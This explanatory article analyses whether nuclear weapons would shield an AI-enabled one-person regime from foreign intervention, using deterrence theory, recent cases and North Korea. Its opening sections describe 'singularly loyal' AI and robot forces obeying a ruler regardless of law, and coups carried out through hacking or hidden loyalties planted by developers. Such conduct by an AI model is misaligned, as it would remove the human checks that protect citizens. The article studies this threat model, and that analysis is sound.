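# Nuclear weapons as protection for a one-person regime against foreign intervention

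## What is the claim that nuclear weapons would protect a one-person regime?

A one-person regime is a state in which one ruler makes the decisions and no party, army or council can overrule or replace that ruler. Political scientists call the nearest existing examples "personalist" regimes. Even these depend on many other people, including soldiers willing to shoot, police willing to arrest, and officials who raise revenue. Artificial intelligence may end that dependence. A ruler whose weapons, surveillance and command systems needed few or no human staff would have far less to fear from a mutiny or a general strike. Foreign states would then be among the few remaining checks on the ruler's power.

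Nuclear weapons might also remove foreign intervention as a check on the regime. The claim is that automated forces would hold down the population and a nuclear arsenal would keep foreign armies out, leaving very little that could end the regime. The usual example is North Korea, a poor dictatorship with a small arsenal, which much richer enemies have left in place.

Totalitarian governments have seldom lasted more than a few decades. *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), a short piece from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers and global risks, lists what has tended to end them: internal resistance, war, and the opening for change when a dictator dies. Automated forces would protect a one-person regime from internal resistance and, on this view, nuclear weapons would protect it from war, but neither would address the ruler's death.

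### Replacing the followers

Very few soldiers can be enough to overthrow a government. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research institute Forethought. Tom Davidson explained why in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so each tries to end up on the winning side. Plotters try to seize the radio station because they succeed by persuading everyone that everyone else has already joined them.

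A sitting dictator faces the same problem in keeping power. Officers obey because they expect other officers to obey, and that expectation can collapse within hours. Soldiers are not enough, either. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power after discontent spread so widely through society that force alone could not make the country work.

Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence piece by piece. Robots and drones that fully replace soldiers would not refuse unlawful orders. AI systems in government offices could run surveillance, censorship and selective prosecution without officials who stall or talk to journalists. AI workers would make strikes ineffective. The ruler could then discard even the allies who had helped seize power. Davidson and colleagues call these AI systems "singularly loyal", meaning that they follow one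 person's instructions regardless of the law or what anyone else says.

Military AI that obeys the head of state could come into use without anyone planning a dictatorship. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and can demand on that basis that military AI follow presidential orders. Fear of a rival's progress encourages haste. Designers may also fail to specify what a machine should do when an order conflicts with the law. Davidson thinks that current US law might permit robot soldiers that just follow the commander in chief. He adds that a plotter would not need full automation, because a loyal tenth of the machines would be enough if the rest did nothing in a crisis.

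Others share this worry. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, listed swarms of fully autonomous weapons among four technologies that autocracies could turn on their own citizens. His main concern about autonomous weapons was too few "fingers on the button", meaning too few people whose cooperation a ruler needs. A forum essay, *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, extends the point to war between states. It argues that modern weapons have been so expensive that only governments with broad popular belief behind them could afford a competitive number. If smart weapons are cheap and mass-produced, an unpopular ruler might also be able to afford enough to compete.

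All this depends on technology well beyond what existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategy and hacking, and robots that can do everything a soldier does. Automation would greatly reduce the ruler's dependence on other people but probably not end it, because whoever can alter the software of an automated army holds some of the power that generals used to hold. Davidson and colleagues describe coups carried out by hacking, or through loyalties that a developer or a foreign adversary has hidden in the systems.

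The paper says little about foreign intervention because it is about the seizure of power inside a country. A footnote acknowledges that if the new rulers controlled only one state, outside actors could prevent them from locking in their rule, unless treaties of non-interference barred them from acting. The paper mentions nuclear weapons only in passing, for instance as a comparison for how far a new technology might shift the balance between states. It does not discuss whether an arsenal would keep outsiders away, which is a question for the literature on deterrence.

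### What deterrence means

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. For example, a government might shelve an invasion because it fears losing its capital. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explain that a defender can make the attacker's goal too hard or too uncertain to achieve, or can threaten a punishment that outweighs the gain. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on the threat of punishment.

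The threat of nuclear retaliation works only if a state could still carry it out after being attacked. This ability is called second-strike capability. For example, a British missile submarine on patrol could still fire after Britain had been destroyed. When both sides have this ability, strategists call the situation mutual assured destruction. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) treats it as a central reason the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war, since each could expect the other to destroy it in return.

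A counterforce strike targets an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that launch them, such as missile silos in empty country, rather than cities. If it leaves the victim unable to retaliate, it is called a disarming first strike, or in older jargon a "splendid" one. Destroying every silo, submarine and mobile launcher within the same hour would achieve this. No state has ever tried such a strike against a nuclear power. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes the attraction of such a war, which could begin and end within hours and leave the defender at the attacker's mercy.

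A decapitation strike aims to kill, capture or cut off a leader before they can order retaliation, for example by bombing the leader's bunker while jamming its communications with the launch crews. The weapons may survive intact. Such a strike matters most for a one-person regime because it has, by definition, no vice-president, cabinet or general staff who can take over the decision to retaliate.

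### Why a much weaker state might be safe

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that nuclear deterrence limits what even a far stronger state can impose on a nuclear-armed opponent. Their reasoning goes back to the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis. Between states without nuclear weapons, the larger economy and the better army matter a great deal. Once nuclear weapons are involved, the outcome depends more on which side cares more about the issue and will accept a higher risk of escalation. Winter-Levy calls this a balance of nerves. It limits coercion because a state under pressure over its territory or the survival of its regime can always raise the risk of nuclear war or a nuclear accident.

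In his examples, one side is much richer than the other. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and its conventional forces are stronger, yet there are limits to what the US can make Russia do. The United States and South Korea together have an economy roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but they still cannot get their way on matters North Korea cares about.

If this is right, it favors a dictator, because hardly anyone has more at stake in a regime than its sole ruler.

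Winter-Levy and Lalwani do not say that nuclear weapons end sanctions, pressure or even outright war, and the comparisons do not isolate the effect of the weapons. Winter-Levy points out that the United States lost to opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan who had no nuclear weapons. But those opponents could draw on large numbers of people prepared to fight for years, and a one-person regime by assumption has no such people. If a foreign army defeated its automated forces, the regime would have no guerrillas to fall back on, so it would need the nuclear threat more than almost any government that has yet relied on one.

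### The four premises

The claim holds only if four things are true.

1. The ruler can launch without the consent of others.
2. Enough weapons survive an attack.
3. Outsiders believe the ruler would use them.
4. The dangers that could end the regime are ones the threat covers.

A little arithmetic shows how the first three fit together. Consider a foreign government thinking about an invasion. Let *a* be the chance it gives to the ruler's launch order going out and taking effect, *s* the chance that usable weapons survive and reach their targets, and *w* the chance that the ruler would really give the order. If *D* is the damage those weapons would do, the invader should expect to lose

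*a* × *s* × *w* × *D*

and invasion pays only if the gain is larger than that. With each chance at 80 percent, the product of the three is about one half. Few governments would accept an even chance of losing a major city in order to remove a foreign dictator. But now let one factor drop to 5 percent while the other two stay at 80. The product falls to about 3 percent, and no amount of strength in the other two can bring it back above 5. *D* is so large that even 3 percent may be enough to stop a cautious government. It may not stop one that sees the regime as a mortal danger.

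The quantities in that product are the invader's estimates. Well-hidden weapons do not protect the ruler against an enemy that wrongly believes it has found them all. Weapons the enemy has located may still protect the ruler if the enemy cannot be sure it has found every one.

The design of a one-person regime creates a problem for the first premise. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and communications by which a state decides on a launch, authenticates the order and carries it out. Lalwani notes that the American version has more than 150 systems, including infrared satellites that watch for launches and fixed and mobile command posts. People work at every stage. A ruler who trusts no officer with a rifle would have to either trust some officers with nuclear warheads or give that job to machines as well.

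AI used by other states could matter most to the second premise, because it could help them find the weapons, block the launch order or shoot down the missiles. States protect their arsenals by putting missiles in hardened silos, moving them around on trucks or sending them to sea, but not all of these options are available to a small or poor country.

Getting nuclear weapons is easier than convincing other states that you would use them. War on the Rocks, an outlet for writing on defence, carried a discussion of a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia or Poland and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. Such a threat ordinarily lacks credibility, because carrying it out would invite Russia's own destruction. The threat is more credible from a ruler defending their own regime than from one defending a conquest, because defeat may mean death anyway. This reasoning applies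 to an army marching on the capital, but much less well to a raid on a single weapons plant or the supply of rifles to an opposition movement, since a nuclear reply would bring about the ruler's destruction when the original action had not threatened it.

The fourth premise, that nuclear weapons can deter the threats the ruler faces, is the easiest to overlook. Nuclear weapons deter governments, and they work best when the attack is unmistakable and the attacker is known. They do not protect a ruler from a stroke or a heart attack. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI systems could go on pursuing a ruler's goals indefinitely, but that would not keep the ruler alive. An automated army also creates a danger that older dictatorships did not face, because a foreign intelligence service might secretly take control of it, and the ruler might find out only when the machines stopped obeying.

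### Inherited and newly built arsenals

How the ruler got the weapons matters a great deal. Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about a coup in the country at the frontier of AI development, which they took in 2025 to be the United States and possibly, in future, China. Someone who seized either state would immediately inherit a working second-strike capability, including missile submarines and, in China's case, road-mobile launchers. The ruler would probably also have some of the best AI in the world, which would reduce the threat of a foreign state using better AI to disarm the regime. But at the start the ruler would depend on existing military personnel to make the nuclear threat real, and Davidson describes American personnel as strongly loyal to the Constitution.

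A ruler who has to build a nuclear arsenal can design the launch system around one person from the beginning, but is otherwise worse off than a ruler who inherits one. The weapons provide no protection until the first ones work, and trying to build them may provoke an attack. The arsenal will also be small for years, perhaps permanently.

Small numbers are a weakness in themselves. Suppose an attack leaves each weapon a 5 percent chance of surviving. Out of 300 weapons the attacker should expect about 15 to survive, and the chance that none does is about one in five million. Out of 20 weapons it should expect one, and the chance of none is 36 percent. (This treats each weapon's fate as independent of the others'. A stolen map of the hiding places would expose many at once, and would hurt a large arsenal too.)

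The surviving weapons then have to get through missile defences. Lalwani thinks American defences would probably stop a lone intercontinental missile, but that their success rate would fall sharply against a barrage. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system, costing around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, that might block North Korea's long-range missiles but definitely not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

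North Korea built its own small nuclear arsenal, so its experience is far more relevant to a dictator who starts without nuclear weapons than to one who takes power in the United States or China.

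## Have nuclear weapons kept other rulers from being attacked or overthrown from outside?

No foreign power has overthrown the government of a state that had nuclear weapons. Since 2003, foreign forces have removed, or helped remove, four well-known enemies of the United States who had none: Saddam Hussein of Iraq, Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela and Ali Khamenei of Iran. Many people conclude that nuclear weapons explain the difference, and analysts quoted in DW's *North Korea watches and learns as US attacks Iran* (2026) think Kim Jong Un agrees.

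They may be right, but the contrast alone cannot prove it. Nuclear states tend to be large, well armed or closely allied with a state that is, and four fallen rulers are a small sample.

### Four rulers without a bomb

Saddam Hussein came closest to a bomb around 1990, long before his fall. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, he ordered a crash effort to make a single weapon from the uranium fuel of Iraq's research reactors. The Gulf War of 1991 interrupted the work, and UN inspectors dismantled what remained. When the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, they said they were removing weapons of mass destruction, but they found no active nuclear programme. They invaded even though they expected to face chemical weapons, and many of their soldiers advanced in protective suits. Baghdad fell within three weeks. The occupiers banned the ruling party and dissolved the army, and an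 Iraqi court later sentenced Saddam to death.

Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. He had little to give up, because although Libya had bought a bomb design and centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, it had assembled only a handful of the machines and much of the equipment was still in crates. An uprising began in February 2011, and in March Western aircraft, soon under NATO command, started bombing Gaddafi's forces. Rebels took Tripoli in August and killed him in October, ending his regime.

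It is hard to say how much a working nuclear arsenal would have helped Gaddafi. Libyans did most of the fighting on the ground, and a ruler can hardly use nuclear weapons against rebels in his own cities. But an arsenal might have kept foreign aircraft away, and without them his forces would probably have retaken Benghazi, the rebels' main city. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, noted that two dictators who had ended their nuclear programmes lost their regimes and their lives within a decade. It argued that the United States should try to weaken the link between giving up a nuclear programme and losing power, because this link gives other authoritarian leaders a personal reason to hold on to their nuclear ambitions.

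Maduro had no nuclear weapons programme. Early on 3 January 2026, American special forces flew into Caracas by helicopter and seized him, and he now faces drug charges in New York. According to Small Wars Journal's *Operation Absolute Resolve* (2026), a CIA team had been in the country since August 2025, studying his daily habits, and more than 150 aircraft suppressed air defences that included Russian-made S-300VM and Buk missiles. The helicopters were back over water about two hours and twenty minutes after they began their approach. The raid killed at least 23 Venezuelan military personnel and 32 Cuban military and security personnel, but no Americans.

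Only the leader fell in Venezuela. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president and still governs. RTVE's *Delcy Rodríguez anuncia indultos a presos políticos* (2026) reports that she announced pardons for political prisoners in early December 2026. Her government has made concessions to survive: Washington has gained control over its finances and foreign policy, talks with the opposition began in August, and the opposition leader María Corina Machado has returned from exile. The Rio Times' *Venezuela Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (2026) still lists the generals among those who hold power.

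Iran was the closest of the four to having a bomb when it was attacked. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. That would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign the same day, and the United States joined it. On 28 February 2026 the two countries attacked again on a much larger scale, and the opening strikes killed Khamenei and many other senior officials.

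The Iranian regime has survived too. Within ten days the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, had announced Khamenei's son Mojtaba as his successor. It is unclear how much Mojtaba rules. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran FM reveals security committee led nuclear talks* reports that he was injured in the attack that killed his father and, as of July, had not appeared in public since. The foreign minister said that he had never met Mojtaba and that a committee of six had run the nuclear negotiations.

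The war has not properly ended. The two governments signed a memorandum in June, but fighting resumed at a lower level in July, and talks had stalled by early November. ABC News' *Tehran's 'finger on the trigger,' Ghalibaf says amid negotiations* (2026) reported then that the United States had struck an Iranian island and that President Trump had threatened to attack a buried nuclear site. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported that the American naval blockade had turned back 163 commercial vessels by 3 December, and that Iran was claiming tankers had hit mines in the strait. In *Survival Is Not Strength*, Mina (2026) distinguishes the regime's survival from whether the war left it stronger or more legitimate.

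Iran's experience is strong evidence against the idea that a country can deter attack by staying a few weeks or months short of a bomb. Few countries have ever come so close without building one, yet Iran suffered two major attacks within nine months. It also had a great many conventional missiles and drones, but the prospect of losses from them did not prevent the war. They did real damage, and one drone strike in Kuwait killed six American soldiers.

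Whether the regime survived the loss of its leader depended partly on the method of attack, since an occupying army can dismantle a government in a way a raid cannot. It also depended on who was left to take over. In Venezuela, the vice-president, the ruling party and the generals were prepared to carry on. Iran had a procedure for choosing a new leader, and its armed forces kept fighting in the meantime.

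A one-person regime has no such successors. Its automated forces might follow their last orders for a while, but a raid like the one on Caracas could end the whole regime, with losses that many governments would accept. Protection from a foreign raid therefore matters more to such a ruler than it would have to Maduro's colleagues.

### Attacks on nuclear states

Non-nuclear countries have often been willing to fight nuclear ones. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, while the United States was the only nuclear power. China attacked American troops in Korea in 1950, and Vietnam fought a nuclear-armed China in 1979. The five cases below are closer to what a dictator would worry about, because the attackers struck or seized land that a nuclear state owned, occupied or claimed.

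| Attack | What the attacker did | What it wanted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt and Syria on Israel, 1973 | Crossed the Suez Canal and attacked the Golan Heights | Land that Israel had taken in 1967 | Israel counter-attacked; ceasefire within three weeks |
| Argentina on Britain, 1982 | Seized the Falkland Islands | The islands | Britain retook them after about ten weeks |
| Pakistan on India, 1999 | Sent soldiers to hold mountain positions near Kargil, on India's side of the line dividing Kashmir | A stronger hand in the dispute over Kashmir | India retook most of the positions and Pakistan withdrew |
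| Ukraine on Russia, 2024 | Entered the Kursk region and held roughly 1,000 square kilometres | To draw off Russian troops and have land to bargain with | Russia regained nearly all of it by spring 2025 |
| India on Pakistan, 2025 | Struck what it called militant sites, and later air bases | To punish the killing of 26 people in Kashmir | Ceasefire after four days |

None of these attackers tried to overthrow the other side's government. Egypt planned to take a strip of land beyond the canal, under cover of its own anti-aircraft missiles, and then negotiate. Argentina wanted islands about 13,000 kilometres from London. Ukraine's army was the first since the Second World War to hold part of Russia, but it held only a border district.

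The 1973 attack on Israel is the hardest case to reconcile with nuclear deterrence. Israel already had a small, undeclared nuclear arsenal, and Egypt and Syria had good reason to suspect it. They still launched a massive assault, and in the first days some Israeli leaders feared for the country's survival. Egypt and Syria seem to have judged that Israel would not use nuclear weapons over the Sinai and the Golan. Their attack shows that some theorists go too far in claiming that uncertainty about whether a state will use nuclear weapons should prevent any conventional attack on it.

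The limited aims of these attacks fit the theory of deterrence, since a threat to use nuclear weapons over a border district is hard to believe. They also fit the simpler explanation that the attackers were too weak to attempt more. Argentina could not have captured London, and Ukraine could not have captured Moscow, even if Britain and Russia had no nuclear weapons.

India and Pakistan offer a better test because India is much stronger and has fought Pakistan both before and after the two countries had nuclear weapons. In 1971 neither had them. India invaded East Pakistan, took some 90,000 prisoners and helped turn the territory into Bangladesh, so Pakistan lost more than half of its population. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998. India has since had several occasions for a large war, including the 1999 fighting at Kargil, an attack on its parliament in 2001 and the Mumbai massacre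 of 2008, but it has attempted nothing comparable to the 1971 invasion. At Kargil the Indian government kept its troops and aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control even while its soldiers were dying in uphill assaults.

This comparison is imperfect because the 1971 war was unusual. Pakistan's army was already fighting a rebellion in the east, and millions of refugees had fled into India. The earlier wars of 1947 and 1965 stayed limited without nuclear weapons. Still, the comparison is some of the best evidence available that an arsenal lowers an enemy's ambitions, and Pakistan was weaker than its opponent, as most dictators' countries would be.

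NATO's behaviour also suggests that nuclear weapons deter intervention. The alliance bombed Serbia in 1999 and Libya in 2011, but it refused to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine in 2022, and Western leaders openly cited the danger of war with a nuclear power as one reason. Russia's conventional forces were also far larger than Serbia's or Libya's, so its nuclear weapons do not fully explain NATO's restraint.

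### Statistical studies of nuclear weapons and war

Researchers have looked for an effect in larger samples but have not agreed. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, some scholars think the spread of nuclear weapons makes nuclear war more likely, others think it promotes peace by making the consequences of fighting worse, and the political scientist John Mueller thinks it has had very little effect.

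Judged by raw counts, nuclear weapons do not seem to protect states from war. One widely used list of conflicts includes sixteen wars between a nuclear state and a non-nuclear one from 1945 to 2010, and nineteen between non-nuclear states. In a world of 150 states, six of them nuclear, there would be 864 mixed pairs and about 10,300 non-nuclear pairs. Mixed pairs would then make up under 8 percent of these pairs but account for nearly half of these wars.

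That does not mean the bomb provokes attack, because nuclear states include the great powers, which send armies all over the world and started many of these wars themselves. The American invasion of Iraq, for example, counts as a war between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state, but it is not evidence of whether a bomb would have protected Saddam.

Researchers use regression analysis to try to correct for such differences by comparing pairs of states that are alike in other ways. Those who did this earlier concluded that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. In 2015, Bell and Miller re-examined the question in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* and found no significant difference in the likelihood of war.

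An estimate as extreme as 2.7 million is usually a sign of trouble with the method. Suppose that 10,000 observations of ordinary pairs, one for each pair in each year, contain 50 wars, and that 300 observations of nuclear pairs contain none. At the ordinary rate, the nuclear group would have only 1.5 wars on average and a 22 percent chance of having none, so the evidence for an effect is slight. But a standard regression has no finite answer in this situation, which statisticians call separation, because lowering the estimated risk for nuclear pairs always improves the fit to a record of zero wars. The computer eventually stops and prints an enormous ratio.

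Bell and Miller also looked at pairs in which only one state has nuclear weapons, the situation a new nuclear dictator would usually face with most neighbours. These pairs had more low-level conflict than others, but not more wars. Bell and Miller suggest that states widen their interests after getting the bomb and so find more to quarrel about. They reject the explanation that nuclear states use the weapons as a shield while bullying opponents whose conventional forces are stronger.

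These results are of limited use for judging whether an arsenal prevents a ruler's overthrow. A study of this design records whether two countries fought, so the seizure of the Falklands and the march on Baghdad both count as wars, although only the second was meant to remove a government. The finding of no significant difference is also compatible with a large protective effect, because there have been so few pairs of nuclear states to observe.

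### How much the clean record proves

No foreign power has overthrown a nuclear-armed government, but this is weaker evidence that the weapons protect a ruler than it seems, because foreign powers seldom overthrow any government by force. By a rough count, they have done so fifteen to twenty times since 1945, including in Hungary in 1956, Uganda and Cambodia in 1979, Grenada in 1983, Panama in 1989 and Iraq in 2003. Over the same period, the world's non-nuclear states have together had about 12,000 years of independence, or roughly 700 years for each overthrow.

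The nuclear states have had their weapons for about 500 years in total. If the bomb gave no protection at all and they ran the same risk as everyone else, one would expect

500 ÷ 700 ≈ 0.7

overthrows among them, and the chance of seeing none would be about one half. The actual record is therefore close to what a coin toss would have produced even if nuclear weapons did nothing. (The calculation treats every country-year as equally risky, which is certainly wrong. A hostile dictatorship in a tense region faces far more danger than Switzerland.)

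Nuclear states were also safer than average to begin with. The United States, the Soviet Union and China would have been nearly impossible to conquer anyway. Britain and France belonged to NATO. Israel had already defeated its neighbours several times, Pakistan had Chinese support, and North Korea had an ally in China and artillery within range of Seoul. The four fallen rulers had no powerful state prepared to fight for them. Russia and China were on good terms with both Maduro and Khamenei, but neither country sent troops to defend them.

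Comparisons of nuclear and non-nuclear states are also biased because a government is more likely to finish a bomb if outsiders are unable or unwilling to stop it. Countries that are easy to attack tend to drop out before they finish, as Iraq did. The states that built nuclear weapons would therefore look unusually secure even if the weapons gave them no protection.

Dictators can survive without nuclear weapons. Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for almost half a century, close to a hostile United States, and never controlled a nuclear weapon, though Soviet protection and an American promise not to invade helped him. Most personalist rulers have no nuclear weapons, and foreign armies leave most of them alone.

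Very few personalist rulers have had nuclear weapons: Stalin in his last years, Mao, two generations of the Kim family and, by many classifications, Vladimir Putin. No foreign power has removed any of them. But Stalin, Mao and Putin each commanded one of the largest armies in the world, so North Korea under the Kims is the only weak country among these cases.

There are still strong reasons to expect nuclear weapons to protect rulers despite this evidence, and India's restraint and NATO's caution are consistent with that. But the historical record alone is too thin to show how large the protection is, so a ruler who counted on it would be relying more on theory than on statistics.

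### The years before the first bomb

A nuclear programme makes a ruler less safe before it makes them safer. A rival that expects to face a nuclear opponent in five years can accept that its position will be worse then, or it can attack now, while doing so is less risky. The ruler could promise not to exploit the weapons later, but nobody could enforce that promise.

*Conventional Wisdom* (Sobek, Foster and Robison, 2012) tested this reasoning on armed conflicts between 1945 and 2001. It compared countries at different stages of a weapons programme and found that the risk of attack rose as a country got closer to the bomb. The study cannot fully separate the effect of the programme from that of existing hostility, since governments with dangerous enemies have more reason to want nuclear weapons. The most famous attacks fit the pattern. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, a Syrian one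 in 2007, and Iran's enrichment plants in 2025.

How outsiders see the ruler also matters. Among countries with the technical capacity for a nuclear programme, those led by former rebels are more likely to become targets in military disputes. Making sacrifices to show peaceful intentions seems not to change this. Other countries would probably be reluctant to trust a dictator who had recently seized power with an army of machines.

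Bombing does not always end a nuclear programme. After Israel destroyed its reactor, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret and put far more people and money into it. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA the day before the June 2025 campaign began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the agency says it still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors have not been back to any of the bombed sites, and Iran maintains that talks about monitoring cannot proceed while it is under military threat, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The attacks destroyed most of Iran's known capacity, but outsiders now know much less about what is left.

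The longer a ruler takes to build a bomb, the greater the risk of a crippling attack before it is finished. If a programme has a 5 percent chance of provoking such an attack in any given year, a ruler who needs ten years has about a 60 percent chance of finishing without one, and a ruler who needs twenty years has about a 36 percent chance.

Personalist rulers are especially likely to take this gamble and are bad at it. In *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) separated dictatorships into types and found that personalist ones were substantially more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Earlier studies had found almost no link between a country's type of government and its pursuit of the bomb, but they had mostly compared democracies with everything else, which puts a party dictatorship with a functioning politburo in the same group as Gaddafi's Libya. Way and Weeks argue that personalist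 leaders worry more about the security of their regimes, which makes nuclear weapons attractive, and that fewer people around them can say no.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, whose book *Unclear Physics* examines the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, writes in Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016) that personalist dictators are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons but less likely to get them. Building a bomb takes thousands of competent people, years of work, and a leader who can tell whether they are making progress. Dictators who fear a coup tend to weaken the institutions that could do this. In Iraq, scientists had good reason to hide bad news from their superiors. Libya had so little technical capacity that Gaddafi tried to buy the programme abroad, and then lacked the people to make the equipment work.

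AI might do some of the engineering and report problems that human engineers may hide for fear of prison. That would spare a ruler some of the mismanagement that held back the nuclear programs of Iraq and Libya, and might shorten the dangerous years before a weapon is ready. The ruler would still have to obtain uranium and build large industrial plants, which foreign intelligence services know how to look for.

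Braut-Hegghammer adds that personalist rulers can become more dangerous and less restrained if they do get nuclear weapons. Saddam invaded Kuwait even before his bomb was finished, and so brought on the war that ended the programme. His advisers could not stop him, and forces built to obey one person would not have.

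## How much of North Korea's safety comes from its nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons cannot explain most of North Korea's survival, because for most of its history it had none. The Kim family stayed in power for the 53 years between the Korean War armistice in July 1953 and the country's first nuclear test in October 2006, despite a hostile South Korea and a large American garrison there. The weapons may explain much more of its safety today, since the United States has become better at removing foreign leaders and more willing to try.

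Four other things could have protected the regime: artillery within range of Seoul, alliances with China and Russia, South Korea's opposition to another war, and tight control of its own people. Since 2006 most of these have been present alongside nuclear weapons, so their effects are hard to separate. The years before 2006 show what North Korea could survive without nuclear weapons.

### Survival before the first test

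Foreign armies have tried to overthrow the North Korean regime once. In October 1950 American-led troops captured Pyongyang and pushed on towards the Chinese border. China sent in hundreds of thousands of soldiers and drove them back. The United States had nuclear weapons at the time, while China and North Korea had none.

After the armistice, North Korea gave its enemies many reasons to attack again. *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* (Byman and Lind, 2010) lists some of them. In 1968 North Korea seized the American spy ship *Pueblo* with its crew, and sent commandos to attack the South Korean president's residence. In 1974 an assassin trying to shoot the president killed his wife. North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in the border zone in 1976, and North Korean agents blew up a South Korean airliner with everyone aboard in 1987. Neither the United States nor South Korea responded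 to any of these acts with a major attack.

In 2010, after North Korea had tested two bombs, a South Korean warship sank with the loss of 46 sailors, and investigators blamed a North Korean torpedo. South Korea and the United States responded with about as much restraint as they had shown before North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. If fear of the bomb had been holding them back, we would expect them to have retaliated more forcefully before that test than after it.

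North Korea had a defence treaty with the Soviet Union from 1961, which complicates this comparison. An attack on North Korea could have meant war with a nuclear superpower, so the Soviet deterrent in effect protected North Korea too.

The 15 years from 1991 are therefore a better test. Moscow cut off its aid, a famine killed upwards of a million people, and in 1997 the American commander in South Korea predicted that the North would "disintegrate". Over the same period the United States went to war with Iraq, Serbia and Afghanistan. In January 2002 President Bush grouped North Korea with Iraq and Iran in an "axis of evil". A year later North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the only withdrawal in the treaty's history according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. That March the United States invaded Iraq and left North Korea alone. (American intelligence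 thought North Korea might already have one or two crude bombs, so an attacker could not be sure that it was unarmed.)

The regime's survival in the 20 years since its first nuclear test does not by itself show how much the weapons protect it. Suppose that foreign powers had a 2 percent chance each year of overthrowing a North Korea without nuclear weapons. The regime would have had a 34 percent chance of lasting from 1953 to 2006, so its survival until then would not have been very surprising. It would then have had a 67 percent chance of lasting the next 20 years, even if its nuclear weapons gave it no protection.

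### The crisis of 1994

The United States came close to bombing North Korea in 1994. That May, North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel held enough plutonium for about five or six bombs. The Pentagon drew up a plan to destroy the site with precision weapons. William Perry, the defence secretary, was confident the strike would work without spreading radiation, but he feared it would start a general war. American commanders estimated that such a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military personnel in its first three months, not counting civilians.

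On 16 June, President Clinton was meeting his advisers about sending reinforcements when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung would freeze the programme. Under a deal reached in October, North Korea shut the reactor down in return for fuel oil and a promise of two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bombs. According to Byman and Lind, some American officials reportedly accepted the deal because they expected the regime to collapse before the new reactors were due.

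Carter's call came before Clinton had to choose, so nobody knows whether he would have ordered the strike. But the death and destruction expected from a war clearly weighed on the decision, and most of it would have come from conventional weapons. Seoul is only about 50 kilometres from the border, and roughly half of South Korea's people live in and around it. North Korea has several hundred guns and rocket launchers that can reach the area.

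North Korea's artillery would do far less damage than a nuclear attack, but an enemy can be more certain of being hit by it. North Korea has many guns, and many of them are in hillside tunnels, so a first strike would miss some. Nobody doubts that it would fire them in a war. Analysts disagree widely about how many people would die, because many shells would fail to explode, people would take shelter, and South Korean and American forces would quickly start destroying the guns. Even the lower estimates of deaths on the first day are in the thousands.

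### The crisis of 2017 and 2018

In July 2017 North Korea tested its first intercontinental missiles, and in September it tested a bomb many times more powerful than its earlier ones. In November it tested a larger missile that appeared able to reach all of the United States. By then, President Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury".

After the attacks on Venezuela and Iran, the historian John Delury asked why Trump had not bombed Pyongyang in his first term. In *Tehran, Caracas… Why Not Pyongyang?*, Delury (2026) thinks the United States and North Korea may have been nearer to war during this crisis than people realised. American officials debated a "bloody nose" strike, meaning a limited attack to frighten Kim Jong Un without starting a full war. South Korea's armed forces had plans to kill Kim, which were supposed to deter him but also created a temptation to strike first.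 In January 2018 Trump considered ordering some 200,000 Americans to leave South Korea, which Pyongyang could easily have taken for the start of a war.

Delury offers three reasons why no attack came. Trump was more cautious about using force in his first term. North Korea could have retaliated with nuclear strikes on American targets in the region and perhaps on the US mainland. And South Korea's government had "zero appetite for war". He thinks Kim's gamble on deterrence arguably succeeded.

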